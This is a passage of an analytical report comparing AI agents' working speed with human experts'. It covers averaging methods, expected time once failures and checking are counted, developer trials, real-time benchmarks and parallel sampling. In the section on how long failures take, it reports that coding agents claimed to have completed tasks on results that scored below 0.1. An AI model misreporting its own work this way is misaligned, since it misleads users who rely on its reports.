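These results depend on the judgments of an AI model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. It agreed with human experts on whether GLM 5.2 had done well enough in 23 of 32 comparisons (72%). In the original GDPval tests, human experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. Even so, a different judge would have failed some of the tasks counted here as successes.

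The human times are also uncertain. Zeinali and colleagues used expert times with a median of 2.34 hours for the 220 tasks, while Patwardhan and colleagues list a median of 5 hours for the same set. Using the longer times would roughly double the speed ratios. The GDPval paper itself gives two different averages, 6.7 hours (404 minutes) in the speed calculation and 9.5 hours in the description of the tasks.

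The machines running the AI models handled 20 tasks at once, which usually slows each task down. Qwen3.6-27B finished only 22% sooner on eight chips than on one.

### How averaging changes the answer

Two researchers with the same timings can also report different speed ratios. Suppose an agent does one task in 5 minutes that takes a person 10, and another in 30 minutes that takes a person 600. The ratios are 2 and 20, and there are at least three ways to combine them:

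(2 + 20) / 2 = 11, the average ratio

√(2 × 20) = 6.3, the geometric mean

(10 + 600) / (5 + 30) = 17.4, the ratio of the total times

In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) recommends the ratio of total times because it shows how many working hours a manager would save. The choice of measure can change which side looks faster. In an example Lijo constructed, AI help slows down short tasks and speeds up long ones, so people are 10.5% slower by the geometric mean but spend 10.4% fewer hours in total.

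The GDPval ratios of 90 for GPT-5 and about 9 for GLM 5.2 are both one average time divided by another, which is the same as dividing total times. METR doesn't say how it calculated "several times faster". If it used a geometric mean, as it does for human times, a few very large savings on long tasks would have little effect on the result.

### Giving both sides the same time

Some tasks have no natural end because the result can always be improved. The seven problems in RE-Bench, which Wijk, Lin and colleagues introduced in 2024, are examples. One is to write a program that does a certain calculation on a graphics chip as fast as possible, and another is to turn the old language model GPT-2 into a good chatbot. For such tasks, researchers can fix the time and compare the scores.

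With a total of two hours per problem, the best agents of 2024 scored four times as high as human experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the agents, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent. The totals could be spread over several attempts, so 32 hours might mean four eight-hour attempts.

The agents could write and test a solution more than ten times as fast as the experts, which gave them a large early lead. But they gained little from additional time, while people kept improving. The speed ratio on such a problem therefore depends on the target score. The agents were much faster at reaching scores that took people two hours. There is no speed ratio for the best scores that people reached in 32 hours, because the agents never reached them. Kwa and colleagues note that the experts could use AI tools, so the human scores may also be slightly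 higher than unaided people would get.

By 2026, the point where people overtake agents had probably moved well beyond eight hours, at least for well-defined technical problems. GPT-6 Astra solved all but one of the problems in the physics test by Chandra and colleagues. The test's usual limit was eight hours, about an expert's working day, so it came close to an equal-time comparison.

Time horizon estimates are consistent with this. Kwa and colleagues count an agent as successful on a RE-Bench problem if it reaches the average score of people who worked on it for seven to nine hours. An agent with a horizon above eight hours should succeed at more than half of tasks that take people eight hours. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its estimates in May 2026, it warned that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the model's result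 was presumably near or above that limit.

Neither result shows how agents and experts would compare if both had a week. People might still gain more from the extra days, especially on projects where they learn as they go. An agent would also have to use the extra time. Astra sometimes idled when asked to work for longer than it needed.

### The measurements side by side

In studies that count only successful work and publish their figures, agents are usually about 6 to 9 times as fast as people. The ratio of 90 for GPT-5 is much higher because every output was counted as finished work. The ratio for desktop tasks is much lower, probably because the tasks take people only about two minutes, which leaves little time to save.

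| Tasks | AI system | Human time | AI time | Speed ratio | Are failures included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software tasks (METR) | Various agents | Seconds to 30 hours | Not published | "Several" | No |
| 16 office tasks (Wang and colleagues) | Four agents, 2025 | Not given | 11.7% of human time | 8.5 | No |
| GDPval (Patwardhan and colleagues) | GPT-5 | 404 minutes | 4.5 minutes | 90 | Yes, as if they were successes |
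| GDPval (OpenAI) | GPT-5.2 Thinking | Not given | Not given | Over 11 | Not stated |
| GDPval, unaided experts (Zeinali and colleagues) | GLM 5.2 | 3.2 hours | 22 minutes | 9 | No |
| GDPval, experts using AI (Zeinali and colleagues) | GLM 5.2 | Not given | 16.3% of human time | 6 | No |
| Desktop tasks (Aggarwal and colleagues) | GPT-6 Astra, low reasoning | About 2 minutes | 89.5 seconds | 1.3 | Yes, about 9% of the score |

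## Failed attempts, checking and rework

A user who gives an agent a task needs a correct result and doesn't know in advance which attempt will produce one. Timing only successful attempts leaves out the time spent waiting for failed ones and discovering that they failed. Adding failed runs to the average doesn't solve the problem. In the office tasks that Wang and colleagues studied, agents had a speed ratio of 8.5 on successful work and 8.8 with failures included. The researchers stopped the clock at the end of a failed run, but a user who needed the work would have had to try again.

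### Expected time to an accepted result

Suppose a user runs an agent, checks the result and starts again from scratch if it is wrong. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt succeeds, *S* the time a successful attempt takes, *F* the time a failed one takes and *C* the time for a check. With probability *p*, the user is done after *S* + *C*. Otherwise, the user has spent *F* + *C* and is back at the start, with the same expected time *E* still ahead:

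$$E = p\,(S + C) + (1-p)\,(F + C + E)$$

Solving for *E* gives

$$E = S + C + \frac{1-p}{p}\,(F + C)$$

The fraction is the average number of failures before the first success. It is 1 if half of all attempts succeed, and 3 if a quarter do.

In the running example, a successful attempt takes 20 minutes and the expert needs 120. Now suppose that a failed attempt takes 40 minutes, a check takes 15 and half of all attempts succeed:

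20 + 15 + 1 × (40 + 15) = 90 minutes

120 / 90 = 1.33

The speed ratio falls from 6 to 1.33, although the agent works as fast as before. The 90 minutes is an average. Half the time, the first attempt succeeds and the user has the result after 35 minutes. A quarter of cases take two attempts and 90 minutes. The remaining quarter take at least 145 minutes, longer than the expert would have taken. If fewer than about 39% of attempts succeeded, the agent would be slower than the expert on average.

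OpenAI's calculation for GDPval is a special case of this formula. Patwardhan and colleagues assumed that failures take as long as successes, which simplifies the expected time to (*S* + *C*) / *p*. GPT-5 took 4.5 minutes per task, a review took 109, and experts preferred its work 39% of the time:

(4.5 + 109) / 0.39 = 291 minutes

404 / 291 = 1.39

Nearly all of this time is review. Lijo points out that if an expert reviewed every output, GPT-5 could make the work at most 3.56 times as fast, even if it never failed. But the 109 minutes are the time graders took to compare outputs, and an ordinary review might be shorter.

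### When attempts are not independent

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, whatever happened before, but this is clearly wrong for some tasks. METR found that GPT-5 always failed at about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, so repeating those attempts would never have produced a result.

Even without such hopeless tasks, an average success rate can be misleading. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time on half of its tasks and 10% of the time on the other half. Its overall success rate is still 50%, but the easy tasks need an average of 0.11 failures each and the hard ones 9, which makes 4.56 overall:

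35 + 4.56 × 55 = 286 minutes

That is more than three times the 90 minutes that the average success rate suggests. A sensible user would give up on the hard tasks much earlier. Patwardhan and colleagues also considered a user who lets the model try once and then has an expert do the task if the result is not good enough. In the running example, the average attempt takes 30 minutes, and half the time the expert's two hours come on top:

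30 + 15 + 0.5 × 120 = 105 minutes

The speed ratio is then 1.14. This policy is slower than repeating attempts when they are independent, but it limits the loss on a task the agent can't do.

### How long failures take

Agents' failures often take longer than their successes. *BIABench* (Pan, Panzeri and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents on 16 image-analysis tasks from published biological studies, such as counting cells or tracking bacteria. All six agents used GPT-5.6 Sol and tried each task three times. Runs that scored below 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 took a median of 21 minutes, compared with 10 minutes for runs that scored at least 0.5. Low-scoring runs were slower for all six agents.

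Much of this gap comes from the tasks themselves. Claude Code took a median of 82 minutes to measure small spots in three-dimensional images, a task on which no agent's average score exceeded 0.05. It took 11 minutes to count cells, a task on which the best agents scored at least 0.85. Among runs on the same task, Pan and colleagues found no relationship between running time and score. The formula describes repeated attempts at one task, so these results don't justify assuming that a failure takes twice as long as a success. If failures in the running example took 20 minutes instead of 40, the expected time would be 70 minutes and the speed ratio 1.7.

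Running time also doesn't show whether a particular run has worked. In 70 sets of three runs with clearly different scores, the longest run scored best 20 times, slightly less often than chance would predict. The agent's own report is no more useful. Claude Code and Codex delivered seven results that scored below 0.1, and each time the agent claimed to have completed the task. The user therefore has to check the result directly.

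Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, reanalysed data on people and freely downloadable reasoning models solving the same puzzles. In the main set, the solver has to infer a rule from coloured grids. Among people who tried the same puzzle, those who solved it spent about 27% longer than those who failed. Models showed the opposite pattern, and Wang's estimates imply that their failed reasoning chains were roughly 1.5 times as long as successful ones on the same puzzle.

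People seem to give up on some puzzles early, while models keep writing. Among failed human attempts, the quickest quarter had a median of 16 edits to the grid and the slowest quarter had 79. The models' failed reasoning chains contained more hedging words, such as "wait" and "actually", than successful chains of the same length.

However, each model tried each puzzle only once, so the comparison is between models that failed a puzzle and other models that solved it, and doesn't show that a model's failures are longer than its own successes. The pattern was less clear in a set of logic problems, where successful chains were longer in one of the two analyses. If failures were 1.5 times as long as successes, the running example would take 80 minutes, and the speed ratio would be 1.5.

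### Automatic checks

Some results are easy for a computer to check. A program can run against a set of tests, and proof-checking software can verify a formal proof. If an automatic check takes one minute instead of 15, the expected time in the running example falls to

20 + 1 + 1 × (40 + 1) = 62 minutes

and the speed ratio rises to 1.9. The gain is largest for reliable agents, because checking makes up more of their total time.

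| Attempts that succeed | Expected time, 15-minute check | Speed ratio | Expected time, 1-minute check | Speed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 35 minutes | 3.4 | 21 minutes | 5.7 |
| 90% | 41 minutes | 2.9 | 26 minutes | 4.7 |
| 50% | 90 minutes | 1.3 | 62 minutes | 1.9 |
| 25% | 200 minutes | 0.6 | 144 minutes | 0.8 |

These figures assume that the check is always right. METR (2026) tested this assumption for SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs with automatic tests. Four maintainers of the projects reviewed 296 repairs by models from 2024 and 2025, without being told who had written them. They would have rejected roughly half of the repairs that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for how strict they were with human work. Some rejected repairs had poor style, but others didn't fix the problem or broke something else. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of about 50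 minutes when judged by the automatic tests, but only about 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers.

Suppose the tests in the running example have the same weakness. The agent needs an average of 62 minutes to produce something that passes, a person then reviews it for 15 minutes, and half of these reviews end in rejection. If the agent has to start again after each rejection, the total is

(62 + 15) / 0.5 = 154 minutes

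which is slower than the expert. Repairing the rejected work would usually take less time. METR's *Research Update* (2025) estimated how long a person would need to finish 15 pieces of code by an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. None was ready to use, often because tests or documentation were missing. The average repair would take 42 minutes, or 26 for the four pieces that passed the automatic tests, compared with the 1.3 hours that the original human work took. With a 26-minute repair after half of the reviews, the running example takes

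62 + 15 + 0.5 × 26 = 90 minutes

and the speed ratio is 1.33 again. The repair times are rough estimates by METR staff who didn't maintain the projects, and newer agents probably leave less to repair.

Another AI model can also do the checking, but it may not check enough. Lijo had Claude Sonnet 5.5 review short financial briefs, in which it could look up nine figures. It let no errors through when told correctly that 30% of the drafts contained one. When told that only 3% did, it usually looked nothing up, and a wrong figure remained in 22.5% of the final briefs. In *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), a set of accounting tasks, all ten models raised the average quality of auditors' working documents by reviewing them, but some documents got worse.

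### People fail too

The calculation so far assumes that the expert always succeeds and that nobody checks the work. If the expert's work needs the same 15-minute check, the human time is 135 minutes and the speed ratio is 135 / 90 = 1.5.

Now suppose the expert succeeds 80% of the time, and failed attempts take 95 minutes because people tend to give up earlier, as in the grid puzzles:

120 + 15 + 0.25 × (95 + 15) = 162.5 minutes

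162.5 / 90 = 1.8

If the expert, like the agent, succeeded only half the time, the ratio would be 2.7. Such failure rates are realistic for people working on unfamiliar projects. METR's contractors had a time horizon of only about 1.5 hours, meaning they failed about half the time at tasks of that length, although METR thinks this is partly because the pay scheme encouraged them to give up. Maintainers who reviewed repairs for METR accepted only 68% of the original human ones, but this reflects disagreement among reviewers more than human failure, since the projects had adopted all of those repairs.

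The same correction can remove an apparent speed advantage. Lijo cites an experiment in which consultants worked on a problem chosen to be hard for GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 and some training in using it took 26.2 minutes and were right 60% of the time. Those without AI took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time. Dividing by the share of correct answers gives the time per correct answer:

26.2 / 0.600 = 44 minutes with GPT-4

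37.7 / 0.845 = 45 minutes without

The consultants with GPT-4 finished 30% sooner but produced correct answers at almost the same rate.

Including review time for both agents and auditors also changes the comparison in accounting. In *FinancialAuditBench*, agents took a median of 7 to 12 minutes per document, while auditors would need an estimated 2 to 12 hours. Neither range includes review by a senior colleague. If an auditor needs two hours for a document and an agent needs 12 minutes, the agent is 10 times as fast. If both then needed an hour of review, the totals would be 180 and 72 minutes, and the agent would be 2.5 times as fast.

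### METR's trials with developers

Researchers can account for failures and checking by comparing how long people take to finish their work with and without AI. This measures the time a person saves by using AI, rather than the speed of an agent working alone.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known trial of this kind, which METR ran in early 2025. Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks in large software projects that they had worked on for an average of five years, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, which was mostly the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%.

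The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. In screen recordings of tasks with AI, they spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and 4% waiting for it. For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, that is about 11 minutes of review and cleanup and 5 of waiting. If the AI had answered instantly, the task would still have taken 14% longer than without AI.

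The size of the effect is uncertain. Lijo reanalysed the data and found a 24% increase in total hours. But the study had only 16 developers, and a stricter statistical analysis of the 19% figure can't quite rule out that AI made no difference. The models used are also long out of date.

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the time per task by 18% for developers from the original trial and by 4% for new ones. Both error ranges include no change. METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. In a progress report, METR (2026) concluded that recent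 models speed developers up, but it could not measure by how much.

Asking people how much time AI saves them isn't a good substitute for measuring it. When METR (2026) published a survey on AI use in May, it warned that the developers in the first trial had misjudged AI's effect on their time by an average of 40 percentage points.

### Reviewing agents' work

People do more checking when they hand over more of the task to AI. In the office tasks that Wang and colleagues recorded, people who used AI for parts of their usual process worked 24.3% faster. Those who let it do the task for them were 17.7% slower, largely because they had to check and debug its output.

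Surveys and company data suggest that checking has since come to take a lot of time. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, cite a survey of 637 scientists in the US and UK. Of those who save time by using AI, 46% spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking the results. Gusev and Bernal Neira estimate that it would take months to review all the notes, paper drafts and proofs that their own agents produced within weeks.

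A colleague usually reviews a software developer's changes before merging them into the project. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, cites data from the company Faros AI on 22,000 developers. Individual developers got more done with AI, but the time spent on reviews grew several times faster than those gains, as did the number of bugs per developer. The data don't show how much of the extra review time was due to AI-written code.

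*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that projects merged agents' pull requests slightly sooner than human ones. The time to merge includes any wait for a reviewer, so it doesn't measure how much work the review took. Agents may also get simpler tasks.

An average can also hide large differences between pull requests. In *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026), a study of 33,707 pull requests by agents, projects merged 28.3% almost immediately. When reviewers asked for changes to the others, agents often failed to make them or stopped responding. Using features such as the size of the change and the types of files, a program could predict which pull requests would take the most effort. The 20% it ranked highest included 69% of those that did, so a project could reject or return many of them before anyone spent much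 time on them.

### Doing other work in the meantime

A person doesn't have to watch an agent work. In the running example, the user waits 90 minutes on average but spends only 30 of them checking, because the agent needs two attempts on average and each takes 15 minutes to check. If the user does something else during the other 60 minutes, the task takes up only a quarter of the two hours an expert would spend on it. Someone with enough separate tasks could therefore get four times as much done if switching between them took no time, though each task would still take 90 minutes on average.

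Some developers in METR's second trial worked this way and found it hard to say how long each task had taken. Epoch AI looked for the effect in the work of 41 core contributors to OpenAI's Codex. It had AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer would need to write each accepted change without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, the estimates added up to more than 24 hours on 8% of the days on which someone contributed, up from 2% a year earlier. The estimates are rough, and without AI the engineers would probably have written less code or chosen different tasks, so the figures overstate the time saved.

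### More reliable agents

Checking should take less time as agents become more reliable, since there are fewer errors to find. In a simple model of checking, Lijo assumes that it takes an average of 5 minutes to find an error if there is one, 10 minutes to fix it and 10 hours to deal with it if it goes unnoticed. The best checking time *V* for an agent whose results are wrong with probability *q* is then

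$$V = 5 \ln\frac{q}{0.0085}\ \text{minutes}$$

An agent that is wrong 10% of the time needs about 12 minutes of checking, and one that is wrong 1% of the time needs less than a minute. If the error rate is below 0.85%, checking takes more time than it saves.

With these checking times, the agent in the running example that is wrong 10% of the time has an expected time of about 38 minutes and a speed ratio of 3.1. The agent that is wrong 1% of the time has an expected time of 21 minutes and a speed ratio of 5.7, close to the original 6. In both cases, about 0.85% of the accepted results would still contain an error.

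To skip the check safely, the user has to know how reliable the agent is. Lijo calculates that to be 95% confident that an agent's error rate is below 0.85%, someone would have to check 352 of its results on that kind of task and find no errors.

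## Tasks that do not wait for the model

A software project stays the same while an agent thinks about it, so a slow answer only delays the result. In a live auction, in a computer game or on a busy street, the situation keeps changing, and a correct decision can be useless or harmful by the time the agent carries it out.

*The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Snake, a game in which the player steers a moving snake. Turning left was safe when the model began its response, but the model took 824 milliseconds to choose that move, and the snake moved every 667 milliseconds. By the time the turn took effect, the snake had moved down a square, and the turn led it into a deadly obstacle. At 50 tokens per second, a model can generate only 33 tokens in 667 milliseconds, which leaves almost no room for reasoning.

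Many benchmarks hide this problem by pausing the game while the model thinks, so its action always applies to the situation it saw. Pan and colleagues tested two models on the same games with and without pausing. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol took an average of 19 seconds to respond. Jev, a "decision model" that picks from a list of actions instead of writing text, took half a second. GPT-6.1-sol did better in five of six types of game when the games were paused. Without pausing, it averaged 1.5 points out of 100, compared with 13.5 for Jev.

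Even a real-time test can miss the effect of delay if it measures only whether the agent finished. In *RT-Safe*, Xu, Ren and colleagues (2026) had eight models navigate the streets of a simulated city. The models reached their destination in 91.3% of runs when the city paused while they decided and 94.1% when it didn't. But without the pauses, collisions rose from 3.3 to 40.7 per run, and the share of runs without any safety violation fell from 19.8% to 0.7%. About 84% of the real-time collisions happened while the model was still deciding. Xu and colleagues also gave the models different instructions for the two modes, so the delay may not explain the whole difference.

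### Realtime-Bench

*Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 50 tasks with deadlines or brief chances to act. Thirty are web tasks, such as winning a live auction without bidding more than $3,600, and 20 are games. The agent typically gets one screenshot per second, with the clickable elements labelled, and responds by clicking, pressing a key or choosing to wait.

Tang and colleagues used three clocks. In real time, the task continues for as long as the model actually takes to respond, including any delay at the provider. With the clock paused, thinking takes no time at all. The third clock charges the model for each token it writes, including its reasoning, whatever hardware it runs on. If it writes *n* tokens before acting, the task moves on by

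$$\Delta t = \frac{n}{64}\ \text{seconds}$$

so a response of 640 tokens arrives 10 seconds late.

The best result in real time was 44% of tasks solved, in one run of GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort. It averaged 42.7% over three runs and solved 36% of the tasks in all three. Other models did much worse, although some solved most of the tasks when the clock was paused.

| Clock | Claude Opus 5, low effort | Claude Opus 5, high effort | Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort |
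|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paused | 62% | 70% | 60% | 70% |
| Charged per token | 44% | 30% | 54% | 34% |
| Real time | 18% | 14% | 28% | 24% |

The real-time figures come from the first of three runs, but the averages are within three points of them.

### When more reasoning makes things worse

Tang and colleagues tested six models with the clock paused, and more reasoning helped all of them. When each token took time, the effect was mixed. Opus 5 fell from 44% to 30%, while Kimi K3 rose from 24% to 36%. Nine models ran in real time at both low and high effort. Averaged over three runs, six did worse at high effort, and the other three gained at most slightly more than a point.

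An older test, *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), shows the same conflict more sharply. It gave agents tasks in a simulated smartphone. In one, the agent has to ask colleagues who is ordering a cab, and order one itself if nobody replies within three minutes. Raising GPT-5's reasoning effort from minimal to high increased its score from 31.9% to 69.2% on tasks that required a long series of actions but no particular timing, but reduced it from 5.2% to zero on tasks that depended on timing. When Froger and colleagues stopped counting the time the model spent generating its responses, its high-effort score on the timing tasks rose to 34.4%, so it could do many of them but was too slow.

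In the simulated city, better decisions did not make up for the extra thinking time. When Xu and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of Anthropic's Fable from medium to a higher setting, its response time grew ninefold, from 5.8 to 51.9 seconds, while the distance it covered per decision rose 11%, from 1.69 to 1.88 metres. Across all eight models, raising the effort above the default slightly reduced collisions during the agent's own actions, from 6.4 to 5.9 per run, but increased collisions during thinking from 34.3 to 56.1.

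### People and agents on the same tasks

Tang and colleagues also recruited 27 people through Prolific, a website for paid study participants, and had five of them attempt each task. The people were much better than the agents at the games but much worse at the web tasks.

| | People | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 72.0% | 31.7% |
| Web tasks | 7.3% | 52.2% |

In the games, people acted every 0.87 seconds on average, while the agents took between 2.9 and 11.1 seconds per action. The test set-up contributes to this gap. People saw the screen move continuously, but even a fast agent that got one screenshot per second could miss anything that happened between screenshots.

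The low human score on web tasks is harder to interpret. Participants could read the instructions for as long as they liked, but they saw the web page only after the clock had started. Tang and colleagues suggest that agents benefit from their knowledge of the subject and take in detailed instructions faster. But the participants were not experts. One task is to stop sales for cancelled cruises in a booking system, and someone who uses such a system every day might do far better. Similarly, maintainers are much faster than contractors on the code they maintain.

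The overall result depends on the mix of tasks. With 30 web tasks and 20 games, the human average is

(30 × 7.3 + 20 × 72.0) / 50 = 33%

which is below Astra's 42.7%. With equal numbers of each, it would be about 40%.

### Why faster output is not enough

The fastest models in these tests did worse than some slower ones. In Realtime-Bench, Jev responded in 0.47 seconds and Astra in 4.0. Jev succeeded in 20% of its attempts, compared with 52.2% for Astra, though Jev tried only the web tasks because it can't read screenshots. In the games that Pan and colleagues used, the fastest model took 0.25 seconds per response and scored 7.4, while the best took 0.82 seconds and scored 16.6.

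Tang and colleagues also varied the time charged per token, which shows how much faster writing would help if nothing else caused delays. At low reasoning effort, Opus 5 solved 30% of the tasks at 32 tokens per second, 44% at 64 and 56% at 128. It solved 62% with the clock paused, as if it wrote instantly. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored between 54% and 60% at every speed, so it hardly benefited from faster writing.

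Yet in real time Opus solved only 18%, fewer than at a simulated 32 tokens per second, even though its normal output is faster, at about 53 tokens per second. Slow output therefore can't explain most of the loss. The rest probably comes from queueing, sending data over the network and processing the screenshots.

In other failures, the agent misjudged time. Tang and colleagues had Astra review the failed real-time runs and name the main cause of each. Of the 2,326 failures it could classify, 19% came from reasoning for too long, 13% from acting when the agent should have waited or waiting when it should have acted, and 9% from missing a change on the screen. In a driving game, Astra saw a gap in the road ahead and free space to the right, but it chose to wait for a second and crashed. Three fast models without adjustable reasoning almost never failed by reasoning for too long, but 26% of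 their failures came from acting or waiting at the wrong moment, about twice the share among the other models.

### Do models know how long they take?

To choose how long to think, a model needs an estimate of how long its thinking takes. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) explains why this is difficult. A model processes tokens and has no measure of the seconds that pass between them. The same 200 tokens might take 4 seconds on one machine and 20 on another, and the prompt doesn't identify which machine the model is running on. Its training text does, however, include information about how long tasks take people.

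Garikaparthi asked models to estimate their time on 68 short tasks before starting them. GPT-5's typical estimate was 6.1 times too long, and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times too long. GPT-5 also had trouble predicting which of two tasks would take it longer, and was right on only 2 of 11 pairs in which the task that looked harder was quicker. Estimates made after the work were also poor, with GPT-4o estimating 30 seconds for agent runs that had lasted ten minutes.

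Newer models still misjudge their time, though by less. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko compared forecasts with actual running times on 222 tasks.

| Model | Median forecast | Median running time | Typical error | Forecasts that were too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 minutes | 6 minutes | 3.8 times | 83% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 minutes | 10 minutes | 2.9 times | 66% |
| Fable 5.1 | 15 minutes | 13 minutes | 2.6 times | 63% |

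The models overestimate how long their own work will take, whereas people usually underestimate theirs. In a smaller preliminary study, Fable 5 estimated that a skilled professional would need about four times as long as it would, and Sol estimated about three times. Both ratios are below the 6 to 9 found in most measurements of successful work, which is consistent with the models overestimating their own times.

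After a run, the models could estimate its length well if the record contained timestamps. Sol's typical error was 7%. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko removed the timestamps and other clues, Sol was off by a factor of 5.4, and Astra and Fable by about 2.6. The accurate estimates had evidently come from the times in the records.

Giving agents a clock is therefore an obvious remedy. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), pairs of agents negotiated the terms of a job. They nearly always reached a deal when the limit was a number of turns. Under real-time limits, they often did much better if they could see how much time remained.

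But a clock helps only if the model checks it in time. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked Fable 5.1 to work on a question for 75 seconds. It thought for ten minutes before first checking the clock, and answered after 15 minutes. Overall, Fable finished within 5% of the requested time in 4% of its runs, compared with 39% for Sol and 63% for Astra.

### Pairing fast and slow models

Since quick models make poor plans and slow ones act too late, several researchers have combined them. Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, built a system called AgileThinker from two DeepSeek models. The slow model, R1, plans while the game continues. Shortly before each step ends, the fast model, V3, reads the current state of the game and whatever reasoning R1 has produced so far, then chooses a move. In one game of Snake, R1 had worked out that eating the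 nearest apple would lead to a collision a few moves later, and V3 used this to steer towards a safer apple.

Wen and colleagues tested the pair on three games, scored from 0 to 1. When they cut the time per step from 32,000 tokens to 4,000, the score of R1 alone fell from 0.92 to 0.05, while the pair's fell from 0.90 to 0.58. V3 alone was fast enough for the time limit, but its score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games got harder, while the pair's fell from 0.88 to 0.50.

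The pair also did best when Wen and colleagues measured time in minutes instead of tokens. But each step of the game lasted six minutes, more than 500 times as long as a step in the Snake example at the start of this section. The experiment supports sharing work between two models, but gives little evidence about reactions within a second.

Pan and colleagues avoided this problem by using the slow model, GPT-6.1-sol, only between games. It studied Jev's failures, tried alternatives in paused games and wrote short instructions for Jev to follow. An instruction might tell Jev to release the jump button before jumping again, for example. They kept new instructions only if they raised Jev's score on a separate set of games. After two rounds, Jev's average score on the final test had risen from 13.5 to 24.2, with gains in all six types of game. This method works for situations that recur, since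 the slow model can't help with a new problem until the game is over.

A single model can also learn when to think and when to act. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on Snake and on Frogger, in which the player guides a frog across a busy road. During training, the game kept running while the model reasoned, and the model received new observations as it did so. The game ran slowly at first and then faster. They compared this model with one trained on paused games and another that had to act within a fixed number of tokens. The table shows results on a Frogger task that none of the models had trained on, at the fastest setting of 50 tokens per step.

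| Training | Won | Lost by acting too late | Lost by a wrong move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paused games | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Fixed limit on reasoning | 24.2% | 0% | 75.8% |
| Running clock | 69.3% | 19.0% | 11.7% |

Schneider and colleagues also built a version of AgileThinker from the model trained on paused games. On unfamiliar tasks in both games, it averaged 18% of the possible reward across all speeds, compared with 83% for the model trained with a running clock. All these systems used a model with only 4 billion weights, so a pair of larger models might do better. The training method also requires researchers to slow down the clock, which they can do in a simulation but not on a real street.

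## Running several attempts at once

If half of an agent's attempts fail, a user who runs them one after another has to wait through any failures before getting a success. An operator with enough machines can instead run several independent attempts at once and keep one result. Researchers call this parallel sampling.

### What several attempts gain

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

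$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

An agent that succeeds only 20% of the time therefore has an 89% chance of at least one success in ten attempts:

1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup> = 0.89

Ten attempts need ten times the compute of one. The elapsed time depends on whether all of them have to finish. An operator that can recognise a success immediately can stop the other attempts, so the user waits only for the first success. If the operator has to compare all the results, the user waits for the slowest attempt, and this wait grows with the number of attempts. For example, if a tenth of attempts take more than an hour, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten will.

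In the running example, a successful attempt takes 20 minutes, a failed one takes 40, and half of all attempts succeed. With three attempts at once, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.5<sup>3</sup> = 0.875

All three attempts end within 40 minutes, so the user has an 87.5% chance of a correct result by then. Running three attempts takes three times the compute, an average of 90 minutes of agent time instead of 30.

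The user still has to find the correct result. At 15 minutes per check, one person may need 45 minutes to check all three, which brings the total to 85 minutes. The table shows the average time if the user starts three new attempts whenever all three fail. With the 15-minute check, the user waits for all three attempts to end, then checks them in random order. The 1-minute check is automatic and runs on each result as it arrives.

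| Method | Expected time | Speed ratio |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt at a time, 15-minute check | 90 minutes | 1.3 |
| Three at once, 15-minute check | 73 minutes | 1.6 |
| One attempt at a time, 1-minute check | 62 minutes | 1.9 |
| Three at once, 1-minute check | 27 minutes | 4.5 |

Checking results by hand as they arrive would reduce the 73 minutes to 47, but only because successes finish first in this example. In the biological image analysis tests by Pan and colleagues, running time didn't show which attempts at a task had worked.

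The user can't get a result before the fastest successful attempt ends, however many attempts the operator starts. In the running example, that attempt takes 20 minutes, so the speed ratio can't exceed 6. Parallel sampling can only save the time that failures and slow attempts would otherwise add.

### Choosing one of the results

The fastest way to choose is to take the first result that passes a check, such as a set of software tests or a proof checker. This works well only if the check rarely passes wrong results. Suppose that 20% of attempts are correct and that a tenth of the wrong ones also pass. Out of 100 attempts, 20 correct and 8 wrong ones pass, so the first result to pass is correct

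20 / 28 = 71%

of the time, if correct and wrong attempts take equally long. More attempts make it more likely that something passes, but they don't raise the 71%. With ten attempts, the user ends up with a correct result 69% of the time instead of 89%.

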